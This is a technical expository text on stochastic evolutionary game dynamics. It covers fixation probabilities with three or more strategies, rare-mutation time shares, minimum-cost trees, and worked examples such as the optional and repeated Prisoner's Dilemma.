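Although Chalub and Souza say that they do not focus on how the processes develop over time, they suggest that lasting mixtures are rare except perhaps in populations of intermediate size. They add that this may help to explain Lewontin's paradox, the observation that large populations have much less genetic diversity than neutral theory predicts. The theorem does not support this suggestion, since a larger population keeps a stable mixture for longer. Chalub and Souza also calculated that, in populations of 100, mixtures far from one half break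 down faster. This agrees with Assaf and Mobilia's exponents and is a real limitation in small populations, but the waiting time still grows with N.

When mutation is possible, new mutants are likely to appear while the old mixture is still present, because the mixture lasts so long. This violates the assumption, made by some methods, that each mutant takes over or dies out before the next one appears.

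### Mixed populations and mixed strategies

A population in which half the players always cooperate and half always defect has the same average behaviour as one in which every player cooperates half the time. Both correspond to the same state of the replicator equation for the two actions. *Emergence of polymorphism in stochastic evolutionary games* (Nunn, Ortgiese and Rogers, 2026) studies which of the two a finite population reaches in the Hawk-Dove (Snowdrift) game when the copying probability is linear in the payoff difference.

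In the main case, the population contains pure Hawks, pure Doves and players who choose Hawk half the time. Selection quickly brings the overall frequency of Hawk to one half. Many combinations of the three types give this frequency, and selection alone does not move the population from one to another. Random fluctuations move it, with a slight bias towards the mixed strategy, until either the mixed strategy has taken over or only pure Hawks and pure Doves remain. If each type starts with a third of the population, the mixed strategy takes over with probability 0.505, compared with one third under neutral drift. This probability does not approach 1 in larger populations, contrary to earlier arguments that random errors would always favour the mixed strategy.

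In the other outcome, Hawks and Doves coexist in a metastable state whose lifetime grows exponentially with the population size. A single mixed-strategy mutant can still take over this population, with a probability inversely proportional to the population size. A few pure Hawks and Doves are far less likely to displace a population of mixed-strategy players.

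## How are fixation probabilities used when there are three or more strategies?

With two strategies, one formula gives the fixation probability from any starting point. The formula still works in a game with three strategies if one of them is absent, but no comparable formula exists for a population that contains all three. Researchers therefore usually assume that mutants appear very rarely, so that at most two strategies are present at once. The fixation probabilities between pairs of strategies then determine how much time the population spends with each strategy in the long run.

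The example in this section is an optional Prisoner's Dilemma. A cooperator pays 1 to give the partner 3, and a defector pays nothing. A third kind of player, the loner, refuses to play, and then both the loner and the partner get 1. These are the payoffs to the row player:

| | against C | against D | against L |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperator (C) | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| defector (D) | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| loner (L) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

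Defectors do better than cooperators, loners do better than a population of defectors, and a group of cooperators does better than loners. In *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games with optional participation*, Szabó and Hauert compare this cyclic dominance to rock-paper-scissors.

### Starting with all three strategies

A population of N players with three strategies has (N + 1)(N + 2)/2 possible states, or 1,326 for N = 50. These states form a triangular grid, with the uniform populations at the corners and the two-strategy populations along the sides. When one player copies another, the population moves to one of at most six neighbouring points.

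As with two strategies, the fixation probability in a state is an average of the values in the neighbouring states, weighted by the chance of each move. But with six neighbours instead of two, each equation contains too many unknowns to solve the equations one after another, so a program has to solve them together. The two-strategy formula gives the values on the sides of the triangle, which leaves (N − 1)(N − 2)/2 unknowns, or 1,176 for N = 50.

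For N = 3 there is only one unknown, the state with one cooperator, one defector and one loner. The cooperator earns 0 on average, the loner 1 and the defector 2. At β = 1, the next change in the population is one of these:

| Next change | Probability | Chance that defection then takes over |
|---|---|---|
| cooperator becomes defector | 0.294 | 0.548 |
| loner becomes defector | 0.244 | 0.994 |
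| cooperator becomes loner | 0.244 | 0.274 |
| loner becomes cooperator | 0.090 | 0.918 |
| defector becomes loner | 0.090 | 0 |
| defector becomes cooperator | 0.040 | 0 |

Multiplying across and adding up gives defection a fixation probability of 0.552. The same calculation gives 0.374 for loners and 0.074 for cooperation.

*Fixation probabilities for the Moran process with three or more strategies* (Ferreira and Neves, 2018) proves that the system of equations has exactly one solution. An average of neighbouring values lies between the smallest and largest of them, so a solution's largest and smallest values occur on the sides of the triangle. The difference between two solutions would be zero on the sides, and therefore zero everywhere. The proof is for the Moran process, but the argument only requires that all six moves have positive probability, which is also true under the Fermi rule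 at any finite β.

A computer can easily solve 1,176 equations, but a population of 50 has 23,426 states with four strategies and more than 12 billion with ten.

Ferreira and Neves also derived bounds that don't require solving the system. Suppose that fitness is constant and that strategy 1 is 10% fitter than strategy 2 and 20% fitter than strategy 3. Strategy 1 is least likely to take over if all its competitors use strategy 2, and most likely if they all use strategy 3. The two-strategy formula gives the probability in both cases. With ten 1-players in a population of 50, the fixation probability is between 0.62 and 0.84, however the other 40 players are divided.

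For games, one can compare the process with a two-strategy process that always assumes the least favourable mix of competitors. In large populations, this gives a lower bound on the fixation probability. One can use this bound to prove that if a strategy is a strict Nash equilibrium, then from every starting point where its share is above some threshold, its fixation probability tends to 1 as the population size N grows.

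The threshold can be much higher than necessary. In one example, the players of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma are defectors, near-tit-for-tat players, or generous players, who always return cooperation and forgive a defection one time in three. The theorem guarantees success for the generous strategy only if its initial share is above 88%. A second argument, which relies partly on numerical calculations, lowers the threshold to 33%.

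### Letting in one mutant at a time

In many applications, the starting mixture matters less than what happens over a long period as new mutants keep appearing. Mutation can bring back any lost strategy, so no state is absorbing. The natural quantity to calculate is therefore the stationary distribution, which is the share of time the population spends in each state in the long run.

In the rare-mutation limit, this calculation becomes much simpler. When a mutant appears in a population of i-players, its strategy either disappears or takes over before the next mutant arrives. The population therefore moves between uniform states, and fixation probabilities give the chances of these moves. The resulting embedded chain has only one state per strategy.

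Fudenberg and Imhof (2006), in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, proved that this shortcut gives the correct long-run time shares. Let ε be a small number that sets the overall mutation rate. Their theorem requires the following:

- Without mutation, lost strategies never return, and every mixed population eventually becomes uniform.
- With mutation, the population can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities change continuously with ε.
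- For small ε, a single j-mutant appears in a population of i-players with probability of about μ_ij × ε per step, where μ_ij is a constant that may be zero. The probability that several mutants appear at once is negligible compared with ε.
- The embedded chain has only one stationary distribution.

The Fermi rule meets the first requirement at any finite β. It meets the others if, for example, the focal player occasionally adopts a random strategy instead of copying. Only one player can change at a time, and every mutant has some chance of taking over.

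In the embedded chain, the probability of moving from all-i to all-j is μ_ij × ρ(i→j). Let λ_i be the chain's long-run share of time in all-i. These shares add up to one, and for each strategy the flow out equals the flow in:

λ_i Σ_j μ_ij ρ(i→j) = Σ_j λ_j μ_ji ρ(j→i).

The theorem states that as ε goes to zero with N fixed, the share of time the full process spends in all-i tends to λ_i.

To prove this, Fudenberg and Imhof look at the process only when the population is uniform. The probability that the next uniform state after all-i is all-j is approximately ε × μ_ij × ρ(i→j), because when ε is small, a second mutation is very unlikely to occur before the first mutant type takes over or dies out. The factor ε is the same for every move, so it affects how often the population changes but not the share of time it spends in each state. *Comment on "Imitation processes with small mutations"*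 (McAvoy, 2015) gives another proof, which also covers some processes that can't reach every state from every other.

For small ε, the population spends a share of its time of order ε with exactly two strategies present, and an even smaller share with three or more. The behaviour of mixtures of three or more strategies therefore does not affect the result, so the large system of equations is unnecessary. How small ε must be depends on how long mixtures last.

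### Solving the embedded chain

If all mutants are equally likely, the constants μ_ij cancel. With two strategies, the balance condition becomes

λ_C/λ_D = ρ(D→C)/ρ(C→D).

The strategy whose single mutant is more likely to replace the other is therefore also the one that the population uses more of the time. In the Stag Hunt with R = 6, S = 1, T = 3, P = 2, N = 100 and β = 0.01, a single cooperator is 2.6 times as likely to take over as a single defector, so the population spends 72% of its time at full cooperation and 28% at full defection. Unlike the outcome under the replicator equation, these shares don't depend on the starting point.

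With three equally likely mutant types, the time share of strategy 1 is proportional to

ρ(2→1)ρ(3→1) + ρ(2→1)ρ(3→2) + ρ(3→1)ρ(2→3).

Each product describes one way for the other two uniform populations to lead to strategy 1. Either both lead there directly, or one goes through the other. Exchanging the labels gives the weights of strategies 2 and 3. Dividing each weight by the sum of all three gives the time shares.

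With m strategies, a program calculates m(m − 1) fixation probabilities, each from a sum of N terms, and solves m balance equations. For ten strategies and N = 50, that means 90 fixation probabilities and a chain with ten states.

Relative mutation rates also affect how much time the population spends in each state, even when all mutations are rare. Fudenberg and Imhof illustrate this with the Moran process in a three-strategy game where every strategy is a strict Nash equilibrium. With ten players and equal mutation rates, the population spends 71.6%, 6.1% and 22.3% of its time in the first, second and third states. If players of the second strategy mutate a hundred times less often than the others, the shares become 10.1%, 86.7% and 3.2%, because each visit to the second state lasts a hundred times longer and the order of visits doesn't change.

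### The optional Prisoner's Dilemma with 50 players

Let N = 50 and β = 1, with averaged payoffs. Three payoff differences are needed, one for each pair of strategies.

- Defectors among cooperators always earn (N + 2)/(N − 1) = 52/49 more than the cooperators.
- When there are j loners among defectors, the loners earn (N − 1 − j)/(N − 1) more than the defectors.
- When there are j cooperators among loners, the cooperators earn (j − 1)/(N − 1) more than the loners.

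The first difference is constant, so the simple formula gives ρ(C→D) = (1 − exp(−52/49))/(1 − exp(−50 × 52/49)) = 0.654. Adding up the 50 terms of the general formula gives ρ(D→L) = 1/1.614 = 0.620 and ρ(L→C) = 1/9.796 = 0.102. The reverse probabilities follow from the exact ratio formula:

| Resident strategy | cooperator takes over | defector takes over | loner takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperators | – | 0.654 | 4 × 10⁻¹² |
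| defectors | 2 × 10⁻²³ | – | 0.620 |
| loners | 0.102 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | – |

The population therefore goes round in one direction, from loners to cooperators to defectors and back to loners. Since the three moves must be equally frequent in the long run,

0.654 λ_C = 0.620 λ_D = 0.102 λ_L.

The share of time the population spends in each state is thus proportional to the inverse of the probability of leaving that state. The inverses for cooperators, defectors and loners are 1.53, 1.61 and 9.80, so the population spends 11.8% of the time in the cooperator state, 12.5% in the defector state and 75.7% in the loner state.

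Loners are the most common strategy because a population of loners is the hardest for a mutant to take over. A single cooperator among loners has nobody to play with and earns 1, the same as the loners. When there are two cooperators, each earns only 1/49 more than a loner. A single defector among cooperators, or a single loner among defectors, immediately earns about one unit more than the residents.

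*Optional games on cycles and complete graphs* (Jeong, Oh and colleagues, 2014) studies this game for general costs, benefits and loner payoffs. For well-mixed populations, it uses a Moran process with exponential fitness, which has the same fixation probabilities as the Fermi rule. It also considers several types of loner that differ only in name. If there are two types and all mutants are equally likely, a population of defectors produces twice as many loner mutants as cooperator mutants. In the example, the defectors' share of time falls from 12.5% to 6.7%, the cooperators' share rises to 12.6%, and the two loner types share the remaining 80.7%. Cooperators therefore become more common than defectors, although the payoffs have not changed.

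Under weak selection in a large population, the condition found by Jeong and colleagues implies that cooperators are more common than defectors if the ratio of benefit to cost is above 1 + 4/n, where n is the number of loner types. The ratio must therefore be above five if there is only one type, and the ratio of three used here requires more than two types. Under the replicator equation, by contrast, dividing loners into types does not change their combined share, because copying alone does not create new loners. A modeller who uses the embedded chain therefore has to justify the list of strategies and the mutation rates between them.

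### The same game under the replicator equation

Let z be the share of loners and f the share of cooperators among the players who take part. The payoffs in the table give

df/dt = −f(1 − f)(1 − z) and dz/dt = −z(1 − z)²(2f − 1).

The first equation shows that f falls whenever all three strategies are present, because defectors always earn more than cooperators. So no mixture of all three can stay constant, and no path can form a closed cycle. The second equation shows that loners become rarer while cooperators outnumber defectors, then more common once defectors outnumber cooperators.

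Along each path the quantity

z f(1 − f)/(1 − z)

stays constant, since the changes in z and f cancel. When f is close to 0 or 1, the factor f(1 − f) is close to zero, so 1 − z must be close to zero too. Each path therefore begins near the all-loner state, with a tiny group of participants who are nearly all cooperators. The group grows until half of its members are defectors, then shrinks again, and the population returns to the all-loner state with almost no cooperators among the remaining participants. A path that leaves a rest point and returns to the same one is homoclinic. The tutorial site EvoLudo describes the same pattern for optional public goods games with low returns.

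A population with equal shares of the three strategies is at the turning point of its path, and the share of loners rises from one third from then on. The population approaches the all-loner state slowly, and the share of participants eventually falls roughly in proportion to 1/t.

Every path inside the triangle ends at the all-loner state, but that state isn't stable. If a population is almost all loners but has more cooperators than defectors, it can move far from that state before it returns. The mean-field equation for the Fermi rule has the same kind of paths at every β, because the ratio of cooperators to defectors still falls continuously.

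The population moves from loners to cooperators to defectors and back to loners, as in the embedded chain. Under the replicator equation, it goes through this cycle at most once, because it then approaches the all-loner state and does not leave it again. In the finite population, mutation keeps introducing cooperators among the loners, and eventually one of them starts another cycle. With 50 players, the population therefore spends about a quarter of its time away from the all-loner state.

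### Larger populations spend more time as loners

The fixation probability of a cooperator among loners is

ρ(L→C) = 1/Σ exp(−βi(i − 1)/(2(N − 1))), with the sum running from i = 0 to N − 1.

The terms follow a bell curve whose width grows with √N, so replacing most of the sum by the area under the curve gives

ρ(L→C) ≈ 1/(1 + √(π(N − 1)/(2β))).

For large N this falls as 1/√N. When there are few cooperators, their advantage is so small that their number changes almost at random, and a neutral strategy grows from one player to k players with probability 1/k. Selection starts to help noticeably only when there are about √(N/β) cooperators, so the chance of reaching that number from one cooperator is about √(β/N).

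The other two exit probabilities both approach 1 − exp(−β), or 0.632 at β = 1, because the first mutant has an advantage of about one unit in a population of any size. The loners' time share therefore tends to 1:

| N | ρ(L→C) | cooperators | defectors | loners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.102 | 11.8% | 12.5% | 75.7% |
| 100 | 0.074 | 9.3% | 9.6% | 81.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.025 | 3.6% | 3.6% | 92.8% |
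| 10,000 | 0.0079 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 97.6% |

In the limit of large population size N, the embedded chain and the replicator equation lead to the same state, but convergence is slow. The chain spends about 2.5/√N of its time outside that state, so reducing this fraction tenfold requires a population a hundred times as large.

A strategy can be strongly favoured by selection relative to the neutral benchmark 1/N and still be rare in the long run. With 10,000 players, a single cooperator among loners takes over with probability 79/N, and this advantage over 1/N grows with the population. Yet the population spends only about 1% of its time cooperating. Time shares depend on how the exit probabilities compare with one another, and the probability of leaving the cooperative state is about 80 times the probability of reaching it from loners.

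### What a time share means

In the 50-player example, "12% cooperators" is an average over time. When mutation is very rare, the population at a random moment almost certainly consists of 50 cooperators, 50 defectors or 50 loners, not a mix with six cooperators. The shares also apply across independent populations. If many were observed at the same late time, about 12% of them would consist entirely of cooperators.

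The stationary distribution does not show how long a population keeps one strategy. Suppose a mutant appears once every million steps on average. A population of cooperators then lasts about 3.1 million steps, one of defectors 3.2 million and one of loners 19.6 million. If mutants appear half as often, all three periods double and the long-run shares stay the same. An observer who follows one population for a million steps will probably see only one strategy and learn little about those shares.

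The same difficulty arises in simulations. Hindersin and colleagues warn that a single run can give a badly wrong distribution in a coordination game with strong selection and rare mutation, because the population hardly ever switches between the two uniform states. To save time, they suggest drawing the waiting time until the next mutation directly whenever the population is uniform, instead of simulating every step. Jeong and colleagues averaged over 60,000 independent runs for each setting, with 50 players and a mutation probability of 0.0002. Their results agreed well with the embedded chain, except that mutation shifted the shares slightly towards equality.

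The time shares don't show the direction of change either. In the optional Prisoner's Dilemma, the population nearly always passes through the three states in the same order. But a population that moved back and forth between loners and cooperators, and between loners and defectors, could have the same time shares without any cycle. Telling these cases apart requires the fixation probabilities.

The shares also do not have to match a mixture that the replicator equation predicts. The rock-paper-scissors game used earlier has a stable mixture of 28.8% rock, 49.8% paper and 21.4% scissors. In a large population at β = 2, the embedded chain gives time shares of about 35%, 35% and 30%. These shares are calculated from the probabilities that a single paper player takes over a rock population (0.865), a single scissors player takes over a paper population (0.865) and a single rock player takes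 over a scissors population (0.9997). The stable mixture does not enter the calculation because it requires all three strategies to be present at once, and in the rare-mutation limit one strategy disappears before the third arrives.

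## Which of several strategies does a large population with rare mutation settle on?

In the optional Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of 50 players consists entirely of loners 76% of the time, and this share approaches 100% as the population grows. In many other games, too, a large population in the rare-mutation limit spends nearly all its time at one particular strategy. *Monotone imitation dynamics in large populations* (Fudenberg and Imhof, 2008) shows how to find that strategy by comparing how fast the pairwise fixation probabilities fall as the population size N grows.

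The method covers processes in which at most one player switches strategy per step and, without mutation, players only adopt strategies already in use. When two strategies are present, the odds that one gains a player rather than loses one must depend only on the two strategies' current payoffs and must favour the strategy with the higher payoff. The Fermi rule, the local update process and the Moran process all meet these conditions.

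### The cost of replacing a resident strategy

Let a_ij be the payoff of an i-player against a j-player. For a population of i-players facing j-mutants, two differences matter:

- A = a_ii − a_ji is how much more the residents earn than the mutants while mutants are rare.
- B = a_jj − a_ij is how much more the mutants earn than the residents once mutants are common.

In a large population where mutants have share y, residents earn A − (A + B)y more than mutants. The exact formula for 1/ρ(i→j) is a sum of exponentials of the residents' accumulated advantage, multiplied by β. For large N, the exponent at share y is approximately N × W(y), with

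W(y) = β(Ay − (A + B)y²/2).

The largest terms dominate the sum, so ρ(i→j) shrinks roughly as exp(−N × the maximum of W between y = 0 and y = 1). This maximum is the cost of the move from i to j. It measures the resistance that a mutant strategy has to overcome by luck:

| Relation between i and j | A | B | Cost of the move from i to j |
|---|---|---|---|
| j dominates i | negative | positive | 0 |
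| i dominates j | positive | negative | β(A − B)/2 |
| coordination | positive | positive | βA²/(2(A + B)) |
| coexistence | negative | negative | β(A − B)/2 if A > B, otherwise 0 |
| always equal payoffs | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a coordination game, W peaks at the unstable mixture, y = A/(A + B), because selection favors the mutants beyond that point. If the resident strategy dominates, W keeps rising until no residents remain.

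A mutant can have a cost of zero and still be unlikely to take over. The fixation probability of a mutant that dominates the residents in both comparisons has a positive limit, but that of a neutral mutant is 1/N, and that of a cooperator among loners falls as 1/√N. The cost is zero in all three cases because none of these probabilities falls exponentially with N.

### The cheapest tree

In a tree rooted at strategy i, every other strategy has one arrow pointing to another strategy, and following the arrows always leads to i. The tree's cost is the sum of the costs of its arrows. With three strategies, each root has three trees, one for each product in the time-share formula of the previous section. With four strategies, each root has 16.

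Fudenberg and Imhof use a general result about Markov chains, by which the time share of strategy i is proportional to a sum over all trees rooted at i. Each tree contributes the product of the fixation probabilities along its arrows, multiplied by constants for the relative mutation rates. A tree of cost K therefore contributes roughly exp(−NK), and as N grows the cheapest trees outweigh all others. Their theorem follows:

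- If only trees rooted at i reach the lowest cost, the time share of i tends to 1.
- If no tree rooted at i reaches the lowest cost, the time share of i tends to 0.

The theorem counts only arrows whose corresponding mutations are possible. Relative mutation rates cannot change the outcome if only one strategy is the root of a minimum-resistance tree, because a constant factor cannot offset an exponential one.

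Under the Fermi rule every cost is proportional to β, so changing β does not change the order of the trees by cost. If a single strategy has the lowest-cost tree, it is therefore the same strategy for every β > 0. This holds only in the limit of large N. At a fixed population size the ranking of strategies can change with β, as *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* shows.

When strategies tie for the lowest cost, the costs alone don't determine which one the population settles on. In the optional Prisoner's Dilemma, the moves from loners to cooperators, from cooperators to defectors and from defectors to loners all have cost zero, so each strategy has a tree of cost zero. The population settles on loners because theirs is the only tree without the move from loners to cooperators, whose probability falls as 1/√N. In the rock-paper-scissors game used earlier, the three winning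 moves also have cost zero, but their probabilities all have positive limits. Each strategy therefore keeps a share of the time, and the shares depend on β even in the limit. They are 35%, 35% and 30% at β = 2, and about 44%, 44% and 11% when β is small.

### Three conventions

Suppose that players must choose among three conventions. Two players who choose the same one earn 4, 3 or 2, depending on the convention, and players who choose differently earn nothing. Each pair of conventions forms a coordination game with A = a_ii and B = a_jj. In units of β, the costs are:

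| From | to convention 1 | to convention 2 | to convention 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| convention 1 (payoff 4) | – | 1.143 | 1.333 |
| convention 2 (payoff 3) | 0.643 | – | 0.900 |
| convention 3 (payoff 2) | 0.333 | 0.400 | – |

The minimum-weight tree for convention 1 has arrows going directly to it from conventions 2 and 3, with a total weight of 0.333β + 0.643β = 0.976β. For convention 2, the minimum-weight tree goes from 3 to 1 and then to 2, with a weight of 1.476β. For convention 3, it goes from 2 to 1 and then to 3, with a weight of 1.976β. A large population therefore spends nearly all its time with convention 1.

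The gaps of exactly 0.5β reflect a special feature of this game. Players with different conventions earn the same when they meet, so the exact ratio formula gives

ρ(j→i)/ρ(i→j) = exp(β(N − 2)(a_ii − a_jj)/2).

If all mutants are equally likely, time shares proportional to exp(β(N − 2)a_ii/2) balance the flow between every pair of conventions. They are therefore the exact shares at any population size. At β = 0.1 they are:

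| N | convention 1 | convention 2 | convention 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 63.6% | 25.9% | 10.5% |
| 50 | 91.0% | 8.3% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.006% |

Under the replicator equation all three conventions are stable, and the one the population settles on depends on the starting point. The payoff of convention i is a_ii x_i. A convention that earns more than another grows relative to it, which widens its lead, so the convention with the highest payoff at the start takes over. A population that starts with shares of 20%, 30% and 50% has payoffs of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 and ends up with convention 3, the worst of the three. Of all possible starting points, 47% lead to convention 1, 34% to convention 2 and 19% to convention 3. The mean-field equation for the Fermi rule divides the starting points in the same way at every β, because there too a higher payoff means a higher growth rate.

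The two predictions apply to very different timescales. With 100 players at β = 0.1, about one convention-1 mutant in 900 takes over from convention 3. At β = 1, only one in 3 × 10¹⁵ does. Such a population would in practice stay with whatever convention it first adopted, as the replicator equation predicts, even though in the long run it would spend practically 100% of its time in convention 1. The exponential decay of fixation probabilities makes one strategy win in the limit, but it also makes the wait for that strategy grow exponentially.

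### Languages and stepping stones

The strategy that a large population settles on when mutation is rare need not be the one that attracts the most starting points. *Evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations with strong selection and weak mutation* (Fudenberg, Nowak and colleagues, 2006) illustrates this with a Moran process in which languages compete and fitness equals payoff. Two speakers of language 1 earn 10 each, two speakers of language 2 earn 9 each, and two speakers of language 3 earn 8 each. Languages 2 and 3 are similar enough for their speakers to communicate, and when they meet, the speaker of language 2 earns 7 and the speaker of language 3 earns 8. When a speaker of language 1 meets a speaker of another language, both earn 1.

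Language 2 has the largest basin of attraction under the replicator equation, with 35% of starting points, against 34% for language 3 and 31% for language 1. Yet as N grows, the population settles on language 1 under both the Moran process and the Fermi rule. The barrier between languages 2 and 3 is only 0.25β in either direction, because switching between them loses so little. The barrier from language 3 to language 1 is 1.531β, so the tree from 2 to 3 to 1 has a total barrier of 1.781β. This tree goes through language 3 because the direct step from 2 to 1 alone has a barrier of 1.882β. The lowest totals for trees leading to languages 2 and 3 are both 2.632β.

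Fudenberg and colleagues attribute the difference to the states the population passes through in each model. Under the replicator equation, the population moves through mixtures of all three languages, in which speakers of language 2 benefit from understanding two groups. In the rare-mutation limit, at most two languages are present during any replacement. Language 1 is hard to displace because its speakers earn a high payoff when everyone speaks it.

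In another of their examples, the Moran process and the Fermi rule select different languages. Speakers of language 3 now earn 2.5 with speakers of any other language, while speakers of languages 1 and 2 earn 1 with anyone who speaks a different language. The Moran process settles on language 3. Under the Fermi rule, the minimum-weight trees for languages 1, 2 and 3 have weights 3.254β, 3.754β and 3.504β, so the population settles on language 1. The outcomes differ because of the distinction between linear and exponential fitness discussed earlier. Raising a payoff from 1 to 2.5 has the same effect under the Fermi rule as raising one from 8 to 9.5, but in this Moran process the first increase multiplies fitness by 2.5 and the second by only 1.19.

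### The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose that a cooperator again pays 1 to give the partner 3, as in the optional game but without loners, so that R = 2, S = −1, T = 3 and P = 0. Two players meet for m rounds, and payoffs are averages per round. Fudenberg and Imhof compare four strategies:

- Always cooperate.
- Always defect.
- Tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move.
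- Win-stay, lose-shift, which starts by cooperating, repeats its last move after earning R or T, and changes it after earning S or P.

When neither player uses always defect, both cooperate in every round, so the other three strategies earn the same against one another and replace one another only by neutral drift. Always defect dominates always cooperate. Against a defector, tit-for-tat loses only the first round, while win-stay, lose-shift alternates between cooperation and defection and so loses every other round.

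With any finite number of rounds above one, always defect does better against itself than any other strategy does against it. Leaving it therefore has a positive cost. The cheapest exit is to tit-for-tat, at

β/(4m(m − 1)),

or β/360 for ten rounds. In the other direction, the path from win-stay, lose-shift to tit-for-tat to always cooperate to always defect costs nothing, since it consists of two neutral moves and one that selection favours. Trees rooted at a cooperative strategy must include an exit from always defect, so they all cost more than zero. A sufficiently large population therefore spends nearly all its time defecting, however many rounds there are.

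With infinitely many rounds, tit-for-tat's first-round loss to a defector no longer affects its average payoff. Tit-for-tat then earns as much as always defect in a population of defectors, and more once other tit-for-tat players are present. Its fixation probability falls as 1/√N with population size N, much more slowly than the 1/N of neutral drift. The population now leaves defection sooner than it leaves cooperation, and the fraction of time it spends at always defect goes to zero as N grows.

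Fudenberg and Imhof show that a large population with rare mutation spends two thirds of its time at tit-for-tat and one third at win-stay, lose-shift, if all mutants are equally likely and 2R > T + P. The second condition makes win-stay, lose-shift resistant to defectors, who earn an average of (T + P)/2 against it, which is less than R. This condition holds in the present game, where 2R is 4 and T + P is 3.

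The proportions follow from the flows between the cooperative strategies. Always defect quickly replaces always cooperate, and tit-for-tat in turn replaces always defect, so the population spends little time in either of the first two. Each win-stay, lose-shift mutant in a tit-for-tat population takes over with probability 1/N. A win-stay, lose-shift population can drift to either tit-for-tat or always cooperate, each with probability 1/N per mutant. The population therefore leaves win-stay, lose-shift at twice the rate it enters, and the flows balance only if it spends twice as much time in tit-for-tat as in win-stay, lose-shift.

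If tit-for-tat players produced win-stay, lose-shift mutants a tenth as often, tit-for-tat's share would be 95%. If 2R ≤ T + P, defectors can displace win-stay, lose-shift more easily than by neutral drift, and tit-for-tat's share tends to 1. The textbook payoffs R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1 meet this condition, with both sides equal to 6.

### Populations of middling size

These two limits differ, even though a game with a million rounds hardly differs from one with infinitely many, because the outcome also depends on the population size. A period of cooperation ends when a mutant that always cooperates takes over by drift, with probability 1/N, and defectors then take over. A period of defection ends when a tit-for-tat mutant takes over, with probability ρ. The ratio of time spent cooperating to time spent defecting is therefore approximately N × ρ, which is tit-for-tat's fixation probability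 divided by the neutral value 1/N. As N grows, this ratio first rises like √N and then falls exponentially.

At β = 1, the embedded chain for the four strategies gives these time shares for always defect:

| N | 10 rounds | 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 3.4% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 1.7% |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | 6.5% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

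Tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift split nearly all the remaining time two to one. For example, with 10,000 players and 100 rounds, their shares are 65.5% and 32.8%. Cooperation has the larger share in populations of up to about 1,000 players with 10 rounds, and up to about 220,000 with 100 rounds.

The reason is that selection favors tit-for-tat only when its share of the population exceeds 1/(2(m − 1)), which is 5.6% for m = 10 rounds. A single mutant's descendants often reach this threshold by chance in a population of 100, where it is about six players, but almost never in a population of 10,000, where it is more than 550.

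Fudenberg and Imhof prove the general version of this pattern. For any tolerance, there is a population size N₀ such that, over any range of sizes above N₀, the time shares stay within that tolerance of two thirds and one third if the game has enough rounds. Their 2007 working paper extends the result to other pairs of similar games. At a fixed N, a small change in payoffs changes the fixation probabilities only slightly, so medium-sized populations behave as they would in the other game in the pair. In a large enough population, even a tiny reduction in payoff has an effect, because N multiplies it.

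Under the replicator equation, always defect attracts all nearby populations for any finite number of rounds, regardless of the population size N in the finite model. The equation therefore predicts the correct winner in the limit of large N, but does not predict that cooperation prevails over a wide range of finite sizes.

Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, had already found cooperation of this kind in a finite population without win-stay, lose-shift. The population cycled from always defect to tit-for-tat to always cooperate and back, and its time average could be entirely tit-for-tat, even though always defect was the only strict Nash equilibrium. The Fermi rule gives a similar cycle. With 100 players, ten rounds and β = 1, the population spends 17% of its time at always defect, 82% at tit-for-tat and 1% at always cooperate.

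Tit-for-tat's success depends on players never making mistakes. After one accidental defection, two tit-for-tat players keep retaliating in turn, whereas two win-stay, lose-shift players both defect once and then return to cooperation. *Tit-for-Tat or Win-Stay, Lose-Shift?* (Imhof, Nowak and Fudenberg, 2007) studied the same four strategies with errors. The population settled on always defect if the benefit of cooperation was below a critical value and on win-stay, lose-shift if it was above. It never settled on tit-for-tat, but the presence of tit-for-tat lowered the critical value.

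Errors have a large effect because they break the ties between the cooperative strategies. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* gives an example with 100 players in which a single tit-for-tat player takes over from defectors with probability 0.013, slightly above the neutral 0.01. Players who always cooperate can then easily invade because they avoid retaliation, and defectors exploit them in turn. In a large population, even rare errors can therefore overturn the shares of two thirds and one third found in the error-free game.

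### Why the order of the limits matters

In all these results, the mutation rate goes to zero first, at a fixed population size N, and then N grows. The Snowdrift game with R = 3, S = 2, T = 4 and P = 1, which has a stable mixture at one half, shows what changes if N grows first.

If mutation goes to zero first, the embedded chain gives 88% for all-D and 12% for all-C at β = 1, whatever the value of N. If N goes to infinity first, at a fixed small mutation rate, the stationary distribution concentrates near an equal mix of C and D. Lowering the mutation rate after that moves the population closer to the equal mix, and never to all-C or all-D.

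Which description fits a particular population depends on how long its mixed and uniform states last. With 100 players at β = 1, as calculated earlier, the mixture lasts about 4 × 10¹² steps. A uniform population lasts until a mutant of the other strategy appears and becomes established. A single cooperator among defectors becomes established with probability about 0.63, so if such a mutant appears once in a million steps, all-D lasts about 1.6 million steps. The population then spends less than a millionth of its time in a uniform state, whereas in the embedded chain it is always in one. The chain would be accurate only if mutants were many trillions of steps apart, and the required gap grows exponentially with N.

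Sandholm (2012), in *Stochastic Imitative Game Dynamics with Committed Agents*, describes both limits for two-strategy games with a single function, which for the Fermi rule is

J(x) = β ∫₀ˣ (π_C(s) − π_D(s)) ds.

This is −β times the fitness potential V used earlier. If N grows first, the long-run probability of a state with share x falls as exp(−N × (the maximum of J − J(x))), so the population settles where J is highest. In the Snowdrift game that is the mixture, where J is β/4 above its value at both ends. If mutation goes to zero first, only the two ends count, and the population settles at the higher one. (Here they are equally high, which is why both uniform states keep a share.)

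In dominance games and in coordination games with a risk-dominant strategy, J is highest at one of the ends, so both orders lead to the same state. The order matters in coexistence games, where J is highest between the ends. Sandholm's theorems cover two strategies. With three or more, letting N grow first also allows the population to move between stable states through mixtures of all the strategies, and the costs of pairwise moves do not describe these routes.

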